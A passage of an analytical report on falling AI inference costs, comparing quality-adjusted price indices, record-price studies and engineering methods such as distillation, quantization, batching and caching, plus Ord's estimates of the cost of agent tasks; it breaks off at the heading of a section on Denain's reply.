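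The range of 3 to 18 comes from very few models, with seven record-holders on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks. Whether the rise will continue is disputed. As long as it continues, a company that always uses the best model on a fixed annual budget will complete fewer tasks each year.

### The cost of a correct answer

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) measured the expected cost of one correct answer, including failed attempts. That cost is infinite when no model can solve a problem, so they included a human expert as a fallback. They estimated the expert's fee from typical pay rates and the time a problem takes. For each problem they used the cheapest option, human or machine, and averaged these costs over the benchmark.

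Suppose a benchmark has two problems. A model solves the first half the time at $0.01 an attempt, so a correct answer costs $0.02. It never solves the second, for which an expert charges $15. The average cost of a correct answer is $7.51. If a new model can always solve the second problem at $0.50 an attempt, the average drops to $0.26, even though the new model costs 50 times as much per attempt.

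Something similar happened between May 2024 and February 2025, the period Erol and colleagues studied. A problem from the 2024 AIME competition cost $15.33 on average with an expert and the small model Llama 3.1 8B available, and $2.03 with an expert and the reasoning model o3-mini. Reasoning models cost more per token than the small models, but without them the lowest cost on AIME would have been about five times as high. Removing the small models would have made almost no difference on AIME, though they mattered most for simple arithmetic.

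Erol and colleagues fitted a falling curve to the lowest cost over time. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the cost halved every 2.6 months, or a 24.5-fold drop per year. On AIME it halved every 7.1 months, or a 3.23-fold drop per year.

Those annual figures overstate the fall, because the fitted curve levels off at a floor and the halving times apply only to the part of the cost above it. The curve was also fitted to only ten models over nine months, which is barely one halving on AIME. More importantly, the measure combines cheaper answers to problems that models could already solve with first answers to problems that had needed an expert. The latter have a large effect on the average but don't make existing capabilities any cheaper, so neither 24.5 nor 3.23 is a good guide to how many more copies a budget can support.

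### A price index for a changing product

Statistical agencies have long had trouble measuring price changes for computers, which improve every year and may keep the same price. A matched-model index, which averages the monthly price changes of individual products, works badly for AI because developers rarely change the price of a closed model. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and that Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet came out at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A customer who switched got a better model for nearly the same price, but a matched-model index would show no change.

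The alternative is a hedonic index, which estimates how much more the market charges for better quality and removes that part from the price change. Zhu built both kinds from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. First he needed a single measure of quality. He borrowed a method that testing agencies use to compare students who have taken different exams:

logit(score) = a × (θ − d)

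In this equation, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the values that best fit 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Ten of these benchmarks have scores from models from before and after July 2024, and they are the anchors that link the older and newer parts of the scale.

Zhu then fitted a second equation to the prices:

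ln(price) = α + β × θ + (an effect for each month)

Here β is the price premium for a more capable model, and the month effects track the price at constant capability. He re-estimated the equation for each 13-month period because this premium was shrinking.

The results are in log points, which are differences in the natural logarithm of the price. A fall of x log points multiplies the price by e^(−x), so a 13-fold fall is 2.56 log points. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 log points a year, or about 7%. The quality-adjusted index fell by 0.51 log points a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%, which is a factor of about 1.7.

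All of the quality-adjusted fall comes from better models. The average price on the list rose by 0.07 log points a year, but improvement in the average model lowered the quality-adjusted price by 0.58, for a net fall of 0.51 a year. Half of the total fall took place in February and September 2025. The new entries in February included the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and those in September included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

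These figures replace the ones in the August 2026 version of Zhu's paper, which gave 0.73 log points for the quality-adjusted index (about 2.1-fold a year) and 0.10 for the matched one. The difference comes from August 2026, the only month for which Zhu collected prices live instead of taking them from archived web pages. The two sources covered different listings, and 286 of the 295 listings in July disappeared in August. The median price change was zero among the 203 models that had a price in both months, so most of the apparent fall that month came from the change of source.

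The November revision also withdraws the earlier result on the cost per completed task. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had applied those counts to all the earlier months. His three series for cost per task now range from a fall of 0.48 log points a year to a rise of 0.79, and all three are consistent with no change. They include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's record costs, too few to confirm or contradict the 13-fold figure.

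### Suspect benchmarks and the size of the fall

Zhu's index depends on distances between models on the capability scale, which contaminated benchmarks can distort. He checked whether models of similar overall capability but from different years scored differently on each anchor benchmark, and found such differences on six of the nine he could test this way. This is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, since models from different years differ in other ways. A more direct test would compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly all the models.

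Rebuilding the scale without the six suspect benchmarks cut the estimated price premium for a model one standard deviation more capable than another from 1.00 to 0.48 log points. The average model had improved by about one and a half standard deviations over the period, so halving this premium roughly halves the measured fall in price.

How much the price decline slows depends on how Zhu handles uncertainty in the capability estimates. If he treats them as exact, the annual decline slows from 0.89 log points to 0.38, a difference of 0.51. A standard correction for measurement error reduces the difference to 0.40. His preferred method, which he chose before seeing the results, repeats the calculation with 20 plausible values for each model's capability and gives a difference of 0.17, small enough to be due to chance. The August version of the paper gave a single figure of 0.49.

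Across all these choices, the quality-adjusted price falls 1.4- to 2.4-fold a year (0.34 to 0.89 log points). Zhu doesn't know which of the three methods is right for these data. None gives a fall near 13-fold, so contamination can't explain the gap between his index and the record-price studies.

### Why both 2 and 13 can be right

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) gives a rate close to Zhu's for a longer period. Its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about twofold a year.

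Du's figures are in the same range, but they measure something else because he groups models by price instead of quality. He finds that input prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, with no clear trend for flagships. Grouping by price biases the results toward slow declines, because a model that gets much cheaper moves into a lower group, and the full drop doesn't show up in the group it left. Du's curves also fit the prices loosely. His mid-priced series starts with GPT-4 at $30 per million tokens, although he defines anything above $5 as a flagship.

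| Study | What it tracks | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest token price for a given score | 2022 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Roodman | Lowest cost per question for a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark cost at a given score, unbeaten models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Token price of open-weight models at a given score | Models up to mid-2025 | 3 to 12 |
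| Erol and colleagues | Cost of a correct answer, with a human fallback | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3.2 (AIME), 24.5 (MATH-500) |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted index of token prices | January 2024 to April 2026 | 2 |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted index of token prices | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 (range 1.4 to 2.4) |
| Zhu | Token price of the same model over time | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |
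| Du | Input token price within a price group | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9 (economy), 1.6 (mid-priced) |

Suppose a firm pays $3 per million tokens for a model. A year later, the developer sells a better successor for $3, and a rival offers a small model that matches the old one's benchmark score for $0.25. The lowest price for the old score has fallen 12-fold, but the firm switches to the successor and still pays $3. A quality-adjusted index, which averages over everything on sale, shows a fall between these two, depending on the value assigned to the successor's improvement.

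Demirer and colleagues found that prices in one market either fell steeply or barely changed, depending on the measure. The price of matching the best models of 2023 dropped about 1,000-fold by late 2025. That is 12-fold a year counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, or 17-fold counting from July 2023, when their price data begin. But the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant over 2025 because they kept moving to better models. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet they always had less than 30% of the tokens. Most customers evidently didn't regard the cheapest model with a matching score as a full substitute.

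The twofold rate is often closer to the typical listing than to the typical purchase. Zhu's main index weights every listing equally, regardless of use. In a check on 56 models for which he had OpenRouter usage data, the quality-adjusted price in 2025 fell by 1.94 log points, or about 7-fold, with equal weights. When he weighted the models by the tokens customers used, it fell by 3.07 log points, or about 21-fold. The check uses a small sample from one marketplace and a simpler version of his method, but it suggests that quality-adjusted prices fell much faster for popular models than for the full list, and that an index weighted by use could be closer to 13-fold than to twofold.

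The price of the cheapest option doesn't always fall quickly either. Among models more capable than the median of January 2025, the lowest token price in Zhu's data fell only 1.6-fold a year (0.46 log points). Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell 2.3-fold. These thresholds were modest by 2026, and the price of an old level of performance falls slowly. Zhu also measures the price per token, while Roodman measures the price of answering a whole question, and the two can change at different rates. In the example above, if the rival's small model needs four times as many tokens, the cost of the firm's task falls only 3-fold. The OECD warns that agents use so many more tokens per task that the cost of using AI could rise even as token prices fall.

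The 13-fold rate is a reasonable guide to how quickly the minimum budget for running a capable model is shrinking. The total number of copies also depends on how much the chips can produce. For a fixed level of performance, the best available estimate of how fast that output grows without new hardware is threefold a year, an uncertain figure from *The Price of Progress*.

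## Engineering evidence: how the same capability is made cheaper to run

A threefold yearly gain from the same chips has to come from somewhere, and the place to start looking is the cost of a single token:

cost per token = chip cost per hour ÷ tokens produced per hour

If a provider rents a chip for $3 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second on it, it produces 3.6 million tokens an hour at a rental cost of $0.83 per million. Three dollars is a realistic rent for the H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI work in 2023 and 2024. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At those rates, a million tokens would cost $0.76 or $0.98.

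The price of a task can fall through cheaper chips, more tokens per chip, fewer tokens per task or a lower profit margin for the provider.

How many tokens a chip produces depends on the speed of its arithmetic and of its memory, and Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 combines the two. When B users on the 72-chip rack each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, the memory needs 869 milliseconds to fetch the parameters and another 0.5 per user. The arithmetic needs 1.5 milliseconds per user, 1 for the input and 0.5 for the answer. While the chips wait for memory on one group's answers, they can do the arithmetic for the next group's input, so the slower kind of work sets the pace:

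time per batch = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

This overlap, called chunked prefill, cuts the time at 870 users from about 2.2 seconds to 1.3. Most of the methods below shrink one of the terms in the formula.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. A smaller model has fewer parameters to fetch and less arithmetic to do, so both terms shrink. In the original form of the method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token:

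loss = −Σ p(x) × ln q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the teacher gives to token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Training reduces this number, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%. Ordinary training text would give the student only the word Canberra, while the teacher's probabilities also indicate that Sydney is a much more plausible mistake than Paris.

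Companies rarely publish all these probabilities for their closed models, so developers now mostly train on the teacher's text. The teacher answers a large set of questions, a program discards the wrong answers, and the student learns to predict the remaining answers, including their reasoning, token by token. The loss then reduces to −ln q for each token the teacher wrote. Anyone who can obtain a model's output can do this, with or without the owner's approval.

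The best-known measurements come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 worked examples from R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | 7-billion student | 32-billion student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.5 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
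| LiveCodeBench | 37.6 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family by trial and error, rewarding it for correct answers. That model reached only 47.0% on AIME, so training a small model to copy a strong teacher worked much better. This means a level of performance gets much cheaper once somebody has paid to reach it.

The smallest student in the table scores 95% as high as its teacher on MATH-500, the easiest of the four tests, but only 57% as high on LiveCodeBench. A price series based on MATH-500 would make the two models look nearly equal.

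Companies say little about how they made the small models on sale in 2026, though distillation is probably part of it. Martindale (2026) reports in *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched GPT-5.4's score on a general index at about a thirteenth of the token price. OpenAI says Luna costs about 6% as much per task as models of similar ability did a year earlier.

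Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, though this is an impression rather than a measured result. Some public scores fit it. Microsoft's Phi 4, which learned partly from text written by larger models, matched GPT-4o on science questions, but people who chatted with it rated it lower. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Luna beat Anthropic's much larger Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at nearly 99% lower cost per task. Yet Luna's successor scored about 23.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 53 for Fable 5.1, according to figures collected by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

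A little evidence points the other way. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and he found the drawings from Meta's small Muse Ember comparable to those from Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much. The test is a joke, and a famous one, so the result is weak evidence. The index scores also don't show that distillation causes the brittleness, because a model that was simply small, or that its developer had tuned for certain tests, would show the same pattern.

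### Quantization

Parameters usually come out of training as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds each of them to one of a few levels, which take fewer bits to store. A program takes a block of parameters and picks a step size s, so that the levels cover the largest value in the block. It then stores each parameter w as a whole number:

q = round(w / s)

When the model runs, the chip uses s × q in place of w. Suppose the largest parameter in a block is 0.7 and the whole numbers run from −7 to 7, which fits in 4 bits. The step size is then 0.1. A parameter of 0.234 is stored as 2, which the chip reads back as 0.2, and a parameter of 0.04 is stored as 0. If the block also held a value of 7.0, the step size would be 1 and both parameters would round to 0. Engineers therefore keep the blocks small, so that an outlier makes only the few parameters in its own block less precise.

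Storing a model's parameters in fewer bits reduces the memory it needs. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 16-bit version needs two chips, while the 4-bit version fits on one and leaves more than half the memory free for conversations.

Using fewer bits per parameter also saves time. Epoch AI estimated 869 milliseconds for a batch of 100 users, assuming that Kimi K2.6 uses 4 bits per parameter. At 16 bits, the rack would have to move 2,000 GB for every token instead of 500 GB, and the batch would take 3.5 seconds.

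The loss of accuracy depends on the number of bits. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2024) reports more than half a million evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format caused no measurable loss. Rounding to 8-bit whole numbers reduced accuracy by 1 to 3%, and 4-bit parameters did about as well, provided the rest of the calculation stayed at 16 bits. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) compares models that take up the same amount of memory, across more than 35,000 experiments. Four bits was almost always the best choice, so a large model at 4 bits generally beat one with half as many parameters at 8 bits. The advantage did not continue down to 3 bits.

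Quantization from 16 bits to 4 therefore barely lowers benchmark scores, but a provider can do it only once. A second fourfold reduction would leave one bit per parameter, far below the point where these studies found that further rounding stops being worthwhile. Hosts of open-weight models also don't always make clear which precision they use, so part of a price difference between two hosts can reflect a small difference in quality.

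### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary model, every parameter takes part in producing every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its layers into separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model store a great deal while doing little arithmetic per token.

By Epoch AI's figures, the rack performs 720 million billion operations a second and takes about a millisecond to process 8,000 input tokens with Kimi K2.6, or about 90 billion operations per token. Each parameter in use requires a multiplication and an addition per token, so the model can use at most about 45 billion of its trillion parameters at once, and fewer in practice because that millisecond includes other work. A model of the same size without experts would need more than 20 times the arithmetic.

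That comparison overstates the saving, because an ordinary model wouldn't need a trillion parameters to be as good. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) makes a fairer one. Mixtral used 13 billion parameters per token and beat Meta's Llama 2, which uses all of its 70 billion, on most benchmarks. This is a fivefold saving in arithmetic, though Mixtral was also the newer model, so better training data may account for some of it.

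The router doesn't save memory. With hundreds of users on a rack, their tokens together use almost every expert at every step, so the chips have to fetch all 500 GB each time. The design suits a provider with a lot of traffic. For a person with one graphics card, a distilled model of ordinary design is the better choice, even though it may do as much arithmetic. R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, not much more than its 32-billion-parameter student, but the student fits in a twentieth of the memory.

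### Batching and speculative decoding

Batching, which lets many conversations share each fetch of the parameters, is the largest single saving. The table applies Epoch AI's formula to different numbers of users, assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, or $216 an hour for the rack. The rack's newer chips rent for more than an H100, so the differences between rows matter more than the dollar amounts.

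| Users on the rack | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | $52 |
| 10 | 11,400 | $5.24 |
| 100 | 109,000 | $0.55 |
| 870 | 667,000 | $0.09 |

DeepSeek charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for V4.1-Flash at peak hours, and half that off-peak, according to a comparison by Franzen (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. The discount makes sense if a lightly used rack costs nearly as much to run as a busy one. A small company that hosts its own copy of a large model usually can't keep a rack busy, so it may pay many times more per token than the model's developer does.

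Speculative decoding is another way to reduce the same bottleneck. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. The main model accepts the guesses up to the first one it rejects, which it replaces with its own token. If it accepts three guesses and replaces the fourth, the chips have produced four tokens for one fetch of the main model's parameters. With a suitable rule for accepting guesses, the text is as good as if the main model had written it alone.

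Epoch AI estimates that the best versions of speculative decoding triple the speed of writing output at a given number of users. They don't speed up the reading of input, so the total gain is 1.6- to 2-fold. If writing takes two thirds of the time, for example, the total gain is 1.8-fold. The technique helps only while memory is the bottleneck. On a rack with 870 users, arithmetic is already the limit and speculative decoding adds little, so its savings can't simply be multiplied by those from batching.

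In the 111 measured runs of an earlier Kimi model that Epoch AI used to calibrate its calculation, the chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory speed. Better software can recover some of the unused speed. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes this kind of work, much of which GPT-5.6 Sol did itself. The model rewrote the low-level programs that run on the chips, and this and wider improvements to those programs lowered the cost of serving by 20%. It also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. OpenAI says that distributing requests better among its machines reduced costs "dramatically" but gives no figure.

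### Caching and shorter answers

An agent sends the model its whole history at every step. Suppose a coding job takes 30 steps, starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and adds 1,000 tokens at each step. The agent sends 735,000 input tokens in total, of which only 39,000 are new.

With prompt caching, the provider stores the intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to recompute them when the same text is sent again. At the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Willison, OpenAI charged 1.25 times the normal input rate to store text and gave a 90% discount on reading it back. At Sol's launch price of $5 per million input tokens, the input for the 30 steps costs $3.68 without caching and $0.59 with it, or about a sixth as much.

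The cache works only if the beginning of the text stays exactly the same. OpenAI's software for running agents therefore adds new material at the end, lists the available tools in a fixed order, and cuts off tool output at 10,000 tokens unless the model sets a different limit.

Cache prices now have a large effect on the cost of running agents, though perhaps less than some estimates suggest. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts cache reads at 96 to 99% of spending on tokens in coding agents. He concludes that the cost of using Anthropic's Fable model fell by 70 to 75% when Anthropic cut its cache price from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens in September 2026. His range fits cache reads' share of tokens better than their share of spending. At the old prices, a step that rereads 100,000 tokens and writes 1,000 would have cost $0.10 for reading and $0.05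 for writing, so the cut saves half. When Artificial Analysis ran its benchmark on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, cache reads accounted for $264 of the $2,407 cost, or 11%.

Even with caching, long conversations cost more to run than short ones, because the chips still have to fetch the stored results for every token they write. Epoch AI estimates that, without caching, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation in the rack above, produce one-fortieth as many output tokens when each request has 128,000 input tokens as when it has 8,000.

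Newer models also finish tasks with fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting generated about 5 million to reach a similar score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months.

### Chips

The cost of inference also depends on the price of chips. Epoch AI divided the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. This is close to the 40% annual gain that *The Price of Progress* assumed to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms.

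Performance per dollar improved only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Google's and Amazon's own chips are the most cost-effective in the data, but Epoch AI counts them at what the companies pay to have them made and counts Nvidia's at the selling price, which includes Nvidia's large margin.

Performance here means a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. Epoch AI counts an operation on 8-bit numbers as half of one on 16-bit numbers, so the 49% doesn't include what users gain by moving to fewer bits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares chips at 32-bit precision and notes that they run faster than its chart suggests in the lower-precision formats common in AI.

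The measure also ignores memory speed, which matters more than arithmetic when a model writes text. A rack of GB300 chips, the later Blackwell version, does 50% more arithmetic than a rack of GB200s and holds 54% more in memory, but it moves data at the same 576 terabytes a second. Epoch AI's prices imply that a GB300 costs about 13% more than a GB200. Work that depends entirely on memory speed would cost slightly more per token on the newer chips, even though they do a third more arithmetic per dollar. Across all chips in use, memory speed has been growing somewhat faster than arithmetic, so this pair may be an exception.

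Chip rents can also rise while token prices fall. In November 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, at up to twice the original price, while token prices kept falling, according to 东方财富网's Chinese report on the company's earnings call, *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). A provider paying those higher rents can lower its token price only by getting more tokens from each chip or accepting a smaller margin. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the newest generation, Vera Rubin, had sales of $20 billion in its first quarter and that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy.

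### Falling margins

In the summer of 2026, several companies cut the prices of models they had just released. These cuts are unusually informative about margins because the models stayed the same, so the lower prices must come from more efficient serving or smaller margins. A new model's lower price could also mean that the model itself is cheaper to run.

| Model | Date | Old price (input / output) | New price |
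|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 July | $1.00 / $6.00 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30 July | $2.50 / $15.00 | $2.00 / $12.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 August | $5.00 / $30.00 | $4.00 / $20.00 for three months |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presented the July price cuts as efficiency gains passed on to customers. The gains OpenAI has quantified, 20% lower serving costs and 15% more efficient token generation, together give at most 1.44 times as many tokens for the same money. The largest cut, however, reduced Luna's price to a fifth of its old level. If those gains were the only savings, the new price would cover Luna's costs only if OpenAI's margin on the old price had been at least 71%.

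The unquantified savings from load balancing may explain some of the gap. But they should have helped all three models, and OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and at first left Sol's unchanged. The differences look more like a response to the market. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cuts came three weeks after launch, when they often take months, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Woolf, OpenAI's chart of quality against cost shows that Luna would have compared poorly with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price. That price may also have been high for a model of Luna's class, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* places it roughly in the "nano" tier of earlier model families.

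Other companies also changed their pricing plans at the same time. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that Google halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash until the end of the year, within weeks of its July launch, and that Anthropic cancelled a scheduled price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Google also launched Gemini 4 Argon at $2 for input and $10 for output and announced that both prices would double on 1 December. Temporary prices are better evidence of competition for customers than of the cost of a token.

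Engineering clearly contributed to the later price cuts on new models. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5, which costs 20% less than Opus 5 for input and output, needs less computing to serve. GPT-6 Sol came out in September at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI told Franzen that the new price was permanent and attributed the cut to better inference and caching.

There was no significant price war outside the big companies by the autumn. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the prices of 374 models on that marketplace every day of the month and found 129 cuts and 123 rises. Prices stayed the same for 83% of the models, and about half of the changes returned a model to a price it had had in the previous 30 days.

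The July prices for Luna applied automatically, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) notes for customers who buy through Amazon. Overnight, a firm with a fixed budget could run five times as many copies of Luna. By OpenAI's published figures, the chips running Luna could produce at most about 1.4 times as many tokens as before. If every customer had kept spending the same amount, most of the extra copies would have needed idle chips or chips taken from other work.

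### Whether there is a floor

Cutting margins and rounding to 4 bits are one-time gains. Better software can at most bring the chips up to their rated memory speed, about three times what Epoch AI measured. Further large savings would have to come from better chips, shorter answers or smaller models.

The cheapest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all cost the same in November 2026, $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If a provider earned money only from output, an H100 rented at $2.74 an hour would have to produce about 1,500 tokens a second to break even. The Blackwell rack produces more than 5,000 tokens a second per chip with the much larger Kimi K2.6 when conversations are short and the rack is full, so these prices may well cover costs. The identical prices suggest that the companies are matching each other and haven't necessarily reached a common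 floor.

Epoch AI thinks there is probably a minimum number of parameters for a strong general agent, however well its developer distils it. Nobody has measured this minimum. For easier tasks, it has turned out to be low. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and three years later a model with 3 billion matched its score on MMLU. Agents have to handle much more variety than a multiple-choice test contains, and a small model can store fewer facts. At 4 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model takes up 1.5 GB, compared with 500 GB for Kimi K2.6. A small model can look up what it doesn't know, but every lookup adds steps and tokens.

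The extra tokens that small models use may limit the savings before model size does. Running the Artificial Analysis benchmark cost $1,336 with Qwen3.8 27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters, and $2,407 with Gemini 4 Argon at its introductory price, so the small model saved less than half. Muse Ember and GPT-6 Luna, two of the cheapest models, had identical list prices, but Muse Ember scored about 36 on the index at $0.14 a task and GPT-6 Luna about 23.5 at $0.10. The best models scored between 53 and 58. Small models were still some way from replacing large ones in late 2026, but the gap between these two suggests that developers could still improve them.

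Even if a capable agent needs at least tens of billions of parameters, large companies wouldn't be the only ones able to run one. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 GB, just over half the memory of the consumer graphics card that can run Qwen 3.5-35B.

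## Cost records for the newest models, which move the other way

Small models can now match scores that only the largest models once reached, but the best model available at any given time has become more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* reports that this cost has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Zhu found no clear trend in the cost of a completed task across the whole market.

The newest models cost more because they are larger, write more before they answer and work on a task for longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that in the seven years since GPT-2, the number of parameters in the best models had grown 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task 100,000-fold. Without gains in efficiency, the computation per task would have grown about 400 million-fold.

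Tasks don't take longer with every generation, though. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75 minutes per task and its successor roughly 40, according to simulations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The newer model also scored higher, 72.6% compared with 65.7%.

### Why better training can mean longer answers

In October 2025 Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the newest abilities will stay expensive to use. He thinks reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for correct answers, helps mainly by teaching the model to make good use of a much longer chain of reasoning. The first reasoning models could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens as the models they were built from. Their extra training added only about 1% to the training bill, but an answer that used all those tokens cost about 30 times as much. A company can spread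 the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for the longer answer every time.

Ord then compared what a company gets for more training with what it gets for longer answers. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, the mathematics competition. Each covers roughly a hundredfold increase in computing. With 100 times as much inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%, or about half as far. On a scale where each step multiplies the computing by ten, half the slope means twice as many steps:

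required increase in RL computing = (equivalent increase in inference)²

So tripling the length of the answers improves performance about as much as a tenfold increase in RL, and a hundredfold increase in length improves it about as much as a 10,000-fold increase in RL. Ord checked this against later models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 looks similar, but it is weaker evidence because Ord estimates GPT-5's RL from the pattern he is testing.

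This inefficiency hardly mattered while RL was a tiny part of training. Increasing RL tenfold, from 1% to 10% of the computing used in pre-training (the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text), raises the total cost of training by less than a tenth. By July 2025, a chart from the AI company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had used as much computing for RL as for pre-training. Another tenfold increase in RL from that point makes training 5.5 times as expensive, because the total goes from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10. Ord concluded that cheap gains from RL were nearly over. The abstract of the preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, predicts that most further gains from this kind of training will need orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

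### The hourly cost of an AI agent

Two months later Ord asked how the cost of an agent compares with the cost of a person doing the same work. He used data from METR, a research group that times human software engineers on a set of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, had a time horizon of two hours. Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need.

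METR's headline results don't show this, because METR keeps spending until a model stops improving, and sometimes well beyond. Ord worked from a METR chart that plots the time horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending. For each model he found the "sweet spot", where an hour's worth of work costs least, and an approximate saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

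At the task lengths where they cost least per hour, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more near the longest tasks they can handle. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much, roughly $240 instead of $10. At its limit of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer, and failed half the time.

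The models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord considers this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially, in which case METR's trend would outpace what anyone can afford to use.

The evidence for a rising hourly cost is weaker than that. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of o1, and Ord suspects that the models' true costs were several times lower. He had only a handful of models and didn't plot hourly cost against release date. The chart also shows a spending limit per task, not actual spending. A limit high enough for the longest tasks a model can manage is more than a typical task needs, so dividing it by the time horizon probably overstates the hourly cost of an ordinary success. It's much safer to conclude that the newest agents cost more per task because they take on longer tasks. Even at a constant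 hourly rate, an eight-hour job costs eight times as much as a one-hour job and takes up the chips for longer.

### Denain's reply

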